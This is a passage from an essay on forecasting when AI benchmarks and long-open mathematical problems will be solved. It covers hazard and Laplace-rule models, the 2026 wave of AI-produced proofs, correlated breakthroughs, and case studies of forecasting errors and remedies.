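If *a* and *b* are both 1, a benchmark that has stood for five years has a 6/7 chance of surviving another year, and so a 14% chance of falling. It has a 6/11 chance of surviving five more years, and so a 45% chance of falling in that time. The median wait is six more years, because the chance of surviving that long is 6/12, or one half.

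This distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that it gives meaningful probability to outcomes far from the middle. If the hazard were known to be 14% a year, the benchmark would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of lasting another fifty years. With the hazard unknown, the chance is 6/56, or 11%, because the benchmark may be one of the very hard ones. The average wait in this example is infinite, so only the median is worth quoting.

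Long resistance lowers the estimate because it suggests a low hazard. With these parameters, the chance of a fall in the next year is 50% for a new benchmark, 33% after one year, 14% after five and under 5% after twenty. The median remaining wait is always one year more than the benchmark's age, which expresses mathematically Mike Knoop's rule of thumb about the ARC puzzles, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes". When Knoop quoted it in June 2024, the puzzles had resisted for about four and a half years. Under the model, their chance of falling within six months would have been 8%, and o3 passed 85% in that time.

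After only five years, the starting assumptions still matter a great deal:

| Assumed beforehand | Falls within 1 year | Falls within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 falls in 3 years | 30% | 77% | 2 years |
| 1 fall in 1 year | 14% | 45% | 6 years |
| 1 fall in 10 years | 6% | 25% | 15 years |
| 1 fall in 100 years | 1% | 5% | 105 years |

The first two rows assume the same average hazard. The forecaster is more confident in that average when it is based on three falls instead of one, so five years of failure change the estimate less.

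### Years or effort?

When *a* and *b* both equal 1, the model gives the same chance for the next year as Laplace's rule of succession, which says that an event that has not happened in *N* trials has a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Davidson (2021) used a generalised version of the rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate when artificial general intelligence might arrive, while assuming almost nothing about how AI works.

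Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method. The field had 65 failed years between its founding conference in 1956 and 2021, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/67 chance, or 1.5%, of success in the next year. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in 1956, which is absurd for a transformative technology. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", based on how quickly other ambitious projects had succeeded.

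The forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability. The explainer gives Davidson's best guess for this probability as 4%, but after 65 failed years that would imply a 14% chance of success by 2036. His central estimate of the chance of success by 2036, counting by calendar year, was only 4%, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300.

Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson counted trials by the amount of research done and by the amount of computing power used. Both inputs had been growing, so the coming years would contain many more trials than the same number of past years. His central estimates for 2036 were 8% when he counted by research and 15% when he counted by computing power.

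Growing effort can cancel the effect of long resistance. Suppose researchers spend one unit of effort on a benchmark in its first year and double it every year after that. In five years they spend 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and in the sixth they will spend 32. With *a* and *b* again equal to 1, but *b* and *T* now measured in units of effort, the benchmark's chance of surviving the sixth year is (1 + 31)/(1 + 31 + 32), or one half. Its chance of falling is therefore 50%, compared with 14% when time was measured in years. The chance is the same in every other year, because each year's effort is one unit more than all earlier effort combined.

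Better tools cause a different problem, which readers debated in the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. One objected that the earliest attempts at any invention have practically no chance of success. Thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without making an electric light bulb, so their failures wouldn't have been evidence about Edison's chances. Another replied that a lot of invention is trial and error, and that Edison tried thousands of plant materials before finding a good filament. The first reader answered that those trials came at the very end of a much longer process.

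For resistant benchmarks, the first reader seems closer to the truth. GPT-3's failure on the ARC puzzles was poor evidence about reasoning models, which worked differently. A forecaster who restarted the clock when o1-preview came out in September 2024 would have given the puzzles about a 20% chance of falling by the o3 announcement, while one who kept counting from 2019 would have given 4%. But someone has to decide which new methods justify a restart, and a forecaster who restarts the clock for every promising paper will predict many falls that don't happen.

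### Adding a jump to the trend

Davidson's framework is meant for goals where nobody can tell what fraction of the work is done. Most benchmarks have a score, so a forecaster can model the score as a mixture of two possibilities. Either the trend continues, or a new method arrives and the score could be almost anywhere above the trend.

In 2021, the Hypermind crowd forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for the following June. The actual score was 50.3%, and the crowd had given scores at least that high far less than a 5% chance. An illustrative model could put 85% of the probability on a narrow trend around 12.7% and the other 15% on a jump, spread evenly from 15% to 90%. The range from 50.3% to 90% covers 39.7 of those 75 points, so this model would give a score of at least 50.3% a chance of 0.15 × 39.7/75, or about 8%.

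Adding a possible jump to the trend barely changes the median forecast, but it greatly raises the upper end. If the trend part has a standard deviation of three points, the median rises from 12.7% to 13.4%, while the 95th percentile rises from about 18% to 65%. So a forecaster can take a jump seriously without predicting one, and their median alone will show little sign of it.

A 15% weight is easy to choose after seeing the result, but the hazard model is one way to choose a weight beforehand. MATH was about half a year old when the contest closed to entries, and the deadline was nine months away. With *a* and *b* equal to 1, the chance of a jump in that time is 0.75/2.25, or one third, and the chance of reaching 50.3% becomes 18%. Assuming one fall in ten years, rather than one fall in one year, lowers these chances to 7% and under 4%.

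The log score measures the penalty for giving a jump the wrong probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump a 15% chance, another gives it 3%, and they agree on everything else. The second scores 0.13 better when no jump comes, and the first scores 1.61 better when one does. The 15% forecast therefore scores better on average if jumps happen in more than about 8% of such forecasts, or one in thirteen.

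### Where could the numbers come from?

Mathematical conjectures provide the longest record of problems that resisted solution and were then solved. AI Impacts derived its historical rate from a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics that includes cases still open. Suppose mathematicians solved two of five conjectures, at ages 10 and 40, and the other three are still open at ages 20, 60 and 90. Four of the five stayed open past age 10. The conjecture that is only 20 years old can't be counted at age 40, which leaves three, and two of those stayed open past 40. The estimated share still open after 40 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Using only the two solved conjectures would wrongly suggest that all conjectures are solved within 40 years.

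The curve for real conjectures fits a constant 0.6% chance per year that an open conjecture is solved, which gives a half-life of 117 years. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) used a similar list from Wikipedia, with 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones, and got 1% a year.

The two estimates are close, but they share weaknesses. A conjecture that someone proves within five years seldom becomes famous enough for Wikipedia, which makes the hazard look too low. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this, since their list seemed to lack many conjectures with short and medium waits. But people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the hazard look too high.

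The data also can't show whether a constant hazard is the right model. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so most are too recent to have stayed open for long. Hisano and Sornette tried three other distributions, including one with a fat tail, and couldn't tell which of the four fitted best. They concluded that mathematics had changed too much over the centuries for the record to support a firm answer.

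Hisano and Sornette's one forecast, about P versus NP, shows how easily a hazard model can go wrong. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in New Scientist, based on 18 solved problems and no open ones, had given a 50% chance of a solution by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. They attribute that figure to a hazard of 1% a year together with growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% a year also gives 41% over the 53 years between 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, and 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the same hazard gives only 11% for the remaining twelve. Nobody had solved it by the end of 2024.

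Past benchmarks suggest a far higher rate. Models passed 50% on MATH about 1.3 years after its release, and 85% on the three ARC tests after about 5.1 years, at most 1.7 years, and half a year respectively. That is four falls in under nine years combined, or close to one every two years, some fifty times the rate for conjectures. But this sample has a selection bias, since it leaves out every benchmark that people gave up on. The true rate for resistant benchmarks is probably well below one every two years and well above 1% a year, a range too wide to help much in choosing *b*.

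AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities can't supply the weight on a jump either, because the investigators picked cases that looked like jumps.

### The models meet 2026

The wave of AI proofs in 2026 was a hard test for the conjecture models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Since 34 years is 68 half-years, the rate of solutions rose at least 68-fold.

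The old rate agrees well with the earlier studies. Fewer than 32 of 100 problems were solved in 34 years, which implies a hazard of at most 1.1% a year, close to Hisano and Sornette's figure. If the new rate continued, the hazard would be 77% a year, and a problem would have a 46% chance (e^(−0.77)) of remaining unsolved for a full year.

This count depends on how the list was drawn up. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which is better than picking famous ones from memory. The ranking could still favour solved problems, because a solution prompts more papers about the problem, and any mentions from after the solution would raise its rank. But this could hardly explain the whole rise, since the increase would still be at least 34-fold if half of the 32 had made the list only because someone solved them.

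Other lists give lower shares, but all are far above the historical rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model.

| List | How people chose the problems | Solved | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's 100 | Mentions in papers | 32% | Six months |
| ProofAtlas' 500 | Importance, as judged by language models | 18% | One release |
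| OpenAI's 4,000 | Major open problems | About 6% in full | One release |

At 1% a year, mathematicians would have needed about twenty years to solve 18% of a list. The totals may shift a little, since OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, but 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof.

The middle row is easy to misread. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having several language models compare them in pairs, and its October edition contains only problems that still count as open in some form. Of the 500 entries, 238 are simply open, 243 have solutions only for special cases, and 19 are disputed or under review. Anyone who counted solved problems in that edition would conclude that AI had achieved almost nothing, because the solved ones were no longer on the list. A fair count has to use a fixed list and keep every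 problem on it, solved or not.

Some of the 68-fold rise comes from more attempts. Leech and colleagues report that a typical result took about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro setup, so OpenAI could make a serious attempt on thousands of problems in one campaign. Most of those problems had probably received the full attention of only a few specialists. The hazard per attempt therefore rose much less than the hazard per year. It must have risen somewhat, since most earlier models given $300 a problem solved none of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test.

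The models also couldn't account for partial progress on a problem, because their hazard depended only on the problem's age. The Riemann hypothesis had stood for 167 years by November 2026, so Laplace's rule gave it a 0.07% chance of being resolved in any 40 days, close to Claude's much-criticised forecast of 0.05%. But OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and the mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

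### When benchmarks fall together

The model's largest error was assuming that problems are solved independently. Under that assumption, if each of 100 problems has a 1.1% chance of being solved in a year, the chance that 32 or more are solved within six months is less than 1 in 10^45. Making each problem's yearly chance uncertain doesn't fix this, because 100 separate uncertainties average out.

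The solutions arrived together because they had a common cause. On 1 August, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by a single unreleased model, Astra, including solutions to three of Erdős's problems. The October results also came from one campaign, and some depend on each other. One is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate more than one paper.

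A small example shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of ten benchmarks has a 10% chance of falling this year. They may fall independently. Or there may be a 10% chance that a powerful new method arrives, in which case each benchmark has a 73% chance of falling, and otherwise each has only a 3% chance. The overall chance for any one benchmark is 10% either way, but the years look very different:

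| | No benchmark falls | Five or more fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 0.2% |
| Shared method | 66% | 10% |

When several benchmarks depend on a shared method, most years are quiet, so a forecaster who learns from a few quiet years will put the hazard nearer 3% than 10%. When several benchmarks then fall at once, the forecaster is wrong about all of them. Mathematics before 2026 looked like a long run of quiet years. According to djbinder, the most solutions in any one year had been four. Independent problems with the same average rate would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one year with four or more solutions in 34 years, so the data from that period would have given a statistician no reason to suspect a shared shock.

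The first fall is therefore also evidence about the other benchmarks. In the example, once one benchmark has fallen, the probability that the new method has arrived rises from 10% to 73%, and the chance that any given other benchmark falls this year rises from 10% to 54%. If the benchmarks were independent, that chance would stay at 10%.

Allowing for a shared shock would have made the 2026 wave seem unlikely rather than nearly impossible. Suppose a forecaster had kept the old hazard but given a 5% chance to a general breakthrough that multiplied it by 68 for six months. They would have put the chance of 32 or more solutions at between 2% and 3%, while their forecast for any single problem over those months would have risen only from about 0.6% to 2%. But they would have had no basis in the record of conjectures for choosing 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%.

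The models give different forecasts for the 68 problems left on djbinder's list. If all the problems are equally hard and the new rate holds, about 22 will be solved in the next six months. If they differ in difficulty, most of the easier ones have already been solved, and modeling those differences with a gamma distribution with *a* = 1 lowers the forecast to 16 or 17. If effort also doubles, the forecast rises to 26 or 27. Counting the solved problems in June 2027, with the list kept fixed, could begin to distinguish between these forecasts, although another shared shock or a pause in the companies' campaigns would invalidate all three.

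## How should forecasters adjust?

It seems safer to fix particular errors than to raise every forecast about AI, because past forecasts missed in both directions. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd was too low on MATH and too high on robustness. The AI Digest respondents were about right on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. In the table, a remedy counts as tested if somebody used it before the result came out and their forecast can be scored.

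| Cause of error | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staying too close to the current score | Start from the trend, then list possible sources of improvement | Tested on a few questions |
| Too narrow a spread | Practise calibration and allow for a jump | Practice lightly tested, the allowance only plausible |
| Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines | Study the models' mistakes and near misses | Tested once |
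| Stale forecasts | Forecast again after each relevant result | Tested, but not enough alone |
| Results that only a laboratory knows | Weigh insiders' statements and ask why a question has come up now | Plausible |

### Anchoring on the current score

Forecasters often start from the figure they are given and adjust too little, and sometimes that figure is already out of date. The AI Digest survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, which implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline. Applying the same growth to the correct baseline gives nearly $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue actually rose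 4.8-fold.

One remedy is to extrapolate the trend first. On RE-Bench, the respondents who relied most on past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and some of the highest forecasts exceeded 1.82, roughly the maximum possible score. The evidence is weak because few people explained their answers, but it agrees with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where even the participants' median didn't beat simply extending the trend. But on a benchmark that has resisted progress, the trend is nearly flat, so extending it wouldn't predict a jump.

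### Steinhardt's forecast of July 2022

In the best-documented success, forecasters used a list of causes as well as the trend. Less than three weeks after Minerva's result, Steinhardt's research group spent an hour forecasting the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first forecasts, then discussed and revised them. Steinhardt published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, so people could later check how he reached his numbers.

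For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement and a rough size for each. The last column gives the estimates he made a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*.

| Source of improvement | Expected size in points | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a model's answers better than by majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
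| Better balance between model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| Cleaner web text | Small | – |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

The smaller sizes add up to more than 20 points, but Steinhardt expected only some of the improvements to happen. He gave a 75% chance that a large organisation trying to raise the score would gain at least 14 points, a 50% chance of at least 21 and a 20% chance of at least 28.

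He then extrapolated from past progress. MATH scores had risen by 2.9 points a month since early 2021, and at that rate they would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after a first leap, so he also tried 60% of that rate and got 71%.

Steinhardt also estimated the chance of a year with little progress. Six leading language-model papers had appeared since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random, there is an 18% chance of a year without one. He put the chance of a year without a major paper on mathematical reasoning at 33%. If these two events were independent, the chance of both would be 6%. He raised this to 12% because they are probably correlated and because a new model's developers might not report a MATH score.

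He combined these by intuition and got a median of 71%. The Metaculus crowd was at 74%, so he moved his median to 73%. He gave a 10% chance each to a score below 55% and a score above 90%. The result was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, so moving towards the crowd had made his median slightly less accurate.

On MMLU, he calculated that a model combining Minerva's skill in science with Chinchilla's general knowledge would already score 74.2%. Adding five points for easy improvements gave about 79%, while extending the past trend, slowed by a quarter, gave 85%. His median forecast was 82%, and GPT-4's record score of 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile. He expected most of the gain to come from scaling up, and it did. He also expected better step-by-step reasoning to help, but OpenAI didn't use it for that score.

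In forecasting progress on MATH, Steinhardt forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects than the old one. OpenAI trained its record-setting system on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He foresaw better reasoning but was probably thinking of changes to how a model answers, whereas much of the gain seems to have come from training GPT-4 on correct solutions. OpenAI's researchers did improve on majority voting by about 10 points, but they used training data that the contest's rules excluded.

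His lesson was to keep an "other" item on the list for causes nobody has thought of and tricks that companies use without reporting them. The item should also allow for losses and for known improvements that nobody gets around to applying. This is sensible but untested, because the two omissions were worth +2 and −1 points and almost cancelled out. In 2021, an "other" item would have had to allow for a gain of more than 40 points.

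The forecast is also limited evidence that making such lists helps. It covered two benchmarks in the year *after* a jump, when the new method was public. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better overall, with no sign that its members used a similar list.

### Too narrow a spread

A forecaster who doesn't know how wide to make a distribution should usually err on the wide side. If the right distribution is bell-shaped and the forecaster gets the middle right, stating half the correct standard deviation worsens their log score by 0.81 on average, while stating twice the correct one worsens it by only 0.32.

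Practice may help people judge how wide a range to forecast. Steinhardt credited practice for leaving slightly more room at the top of his 2024 MATH forecast, but he is only one person.

Including a separate probability of a jump, as the mixture model does, accounts for resistant benchmarks more directly than widening the whole distribution. But the numbers in the MATH example were chosen after the result was known, so the approach is still only plausible.

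### What is hard for machines?

Moravec's paradox is that machines can be very good at things people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at things people find trivial, such as moving objects around. Dan Mayland told Reynolds that he had to keep his own sense of difficulty from influencing his forecast for the Millennium problems too much. He did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He might have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, or believed too much hype. He thought the first mistake was more likely, because DeepMind was already using its AI, which wouldn't get worse.

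Mayland's approach doesn't always produce higher forecasts than other people's. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Doubling that share every year gives his forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, and he suspected the experts had underestimated regulation and other physical obstacles. Neither question has resolved, so pre-mortems remain a plausible remedy here.

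A forecaster can also look at how a model fails. When the mid-sized Minerva made 256 attempts at each MATH problem, it produced at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on at least 68% of the problems, about 25 points more than majority voting achieved. Steinhardt inferred that the largest Minerva could find the right answer to around 80% of the problems, though it couldn't reliably select it. His group also estimated that calculation errors, which seemed easy to fix, accounted for about 30% of the remaining mistakes. These were good reasons to think that 70% was within reach. A model later scored almost exactly 70%, though mostly by other means.

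Open problems rarely come with such clues, so people tend to reconsider how hard a problem is only after someone solves it. After the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, some suggested that it must have been easier than expected. Häggström cites a reply by Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, who agreed but added that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. Forecasters who change their minds about one problem should also reconsider others they judged the same way.

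### Stale forecasts

Forecasters can decide in advance which events will make them return to a question. The Riemann hypothesis offered two obvious occasions in 2026 before the proof. The first was in August, when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis itself, as Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported, but it made progress on a related question, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even if forecasters saw the attempt as a failure, it revealed that a leading laboratory was working on the problem, and effort had mattered a great deal in the forecasts for Go and the Olympiad. The second occasion was OpenAI's 3/8 result in October.

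When forecasters update, they also have to change their estimates by enough. Superforecasters who answered a new question that autumn still gave only a 10% chance that *any* further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### Results that only a laboratory knows

Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether the Hypermind participant who knew GPT-4's result was right to stay out of the MMLU question. One argued that a prediction market exists to produce accurate forecasts and should welcome inside information. Another replied that anyone who has promised to keep a secret must not trade on it, because that wrongs whoever confided in them. The second seems right about the individual's duty. But if the best-informed people abstain, the crowd's forecast reflects only public information, and anyone using it should allow for results that exist but haven't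 been published.

Even a short delay between a result and its announcement can matter. According to Alpöge's timeline, as reported by Mowshowitz, the proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis was finished on 16 November, four days before the announcement. So a laboratory already had the proof when someone asked Aaronson about the hypothesis at dinner on 19 November.

Outsiders can sometimes infer such things from public statements, and Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem was a good clue for Mayland. But some OpenAI researchers were badly wrong about their own model's chances at the Olympiad, so forecasters should consider insiders' opinions without deferring to them.

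Being asked a question can also be evidence about its answer. Claude overlooked this when it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Suppose a person is 100 times as likely to ask that question if a proof has just appeared. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the probability from 0.05% to nearly 5%. If the person is 1,000 times as likely to ask, the probability rises to 33%. These multipliers are guesses, but any reasonable choice would raise the estimate above 0.05%.

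This applies to a question raised unexpectedly, but not to the Metaculus question on the hypothesis, which had been open for years. Even without this mistake, Claude's figure would have been too confident, because OpenAI's October result was already public. The simplest remedy would have been to search the news before answering.

### The P versus NP market

After a surprise, people can overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He called this an overreaction, although he had no strong view on the new price and thought 5% had been too low.

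Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. That would be justified if the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP was about to be solved as in one where it wasn't. Suppose instead that the chances of the Riemann proof were 30% and 5% in those two worlds, a ratio of six. A forecaster who started at 5% should then move to 24%, and one who started at 15% should move to 51%. So 50% might be reasonable even though the change was too large, if part of the change corrected a starting forecast that was too low.

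The prices for different dates are more suspicious. Traders also gave a 16% chance that someone would solve the problem in the 37 days left in 2026, which Mowshowitz considered too high. Combined with a 50% chance of a solution before 2028, this implies that a solution was four to five times as likely on each of those days as on a day in 2027. That makes sense mainly if traders thought a laboratory already had a solution. Mowshowitz thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, so traders seem to have overestimated the immediate chance and underestimated the later ones.

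The P versus NP market pays out for a solution in either direction. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and a proof of that wouldn't break any encryption. Even so, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described social media users panicking that a solution could break the encryption behind banking. Traders can also react strongly to rumours. During the Labor Day weekend of 2025, unfounded speculation about President Trump's health pushed the price on Vice President Vance taking office that year up to 15%, Fortune reported.

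P versus NP was still open in late November, so it is too early to score the market. Some bold forecasts come true. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that models would work independently for eight hours by mid-2026. By then they could, if a 50% success rate is enough. The same collection quotes David Patterson giving "zero chance" that artificial general intelligence would *not* arrive by the end of the following year. Taken literally, that forecast would receive an infinite log-score penalty if wrong, as would a forecast that a breakthrough is impossible.

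### Surprise and false alarms

How much a false alarm matters depends on who is using the forecast. If preparing for an event costs $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost $20 million, it is worth preparing whenever the chance is above 5%. At 10%, preparing is still cheaper on average, even though nine out of ten preparations will be wasted. But repeated false alarms may eventually lead people to ignore the next warning, and the calculation should include that risk too.

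Forecasters also have to estimate the probability of the harmful event itself. Suppose a bank thinks a solution to P versus NP would have a 1% chance of providing a practical way to break its encryption. The market's move from 5% to 50% then raises the bank's risk from 0.05% to 0.5%.

Similar reasoning explains why someone preparing for a benchmark to fall may plan on a high percentile. Suppose a team in July 2022 was designing a harder test to replace MATH and had to decide how capable a model to design it for. Suppose also that each point they aimed too low would do nine times as much harm as each point they aimed too high. It would then be worth raising the target until the real score was nine times as likely to fall below it as above it. That point is the 90th percentile, which in Steinhardt's forecast was a score of 90%. The actual score was 69.6%, so the team would have aimed about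 20 points too high, which was the less harmful direction to be wrong in.

Steinhardt would still have been wrong to publish 90% as his forecast. A reader for whom overestimates and underestimates are equally bad would need his median of 73%, and couldn't work it out from the higher number. A forecaster should report the whole distribution so that each reader can choose a percentile based on how bad each error would be for them.

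Planning for the early end of a forecast gives little protection if the forecast's distribution is wrong. If a solution to the Riemann hypothesis had been equally likely each year, with a median of 2035, the chance of one by early 2028 would have been 10%. Someone who prepared for that date would still have been more than a year late.
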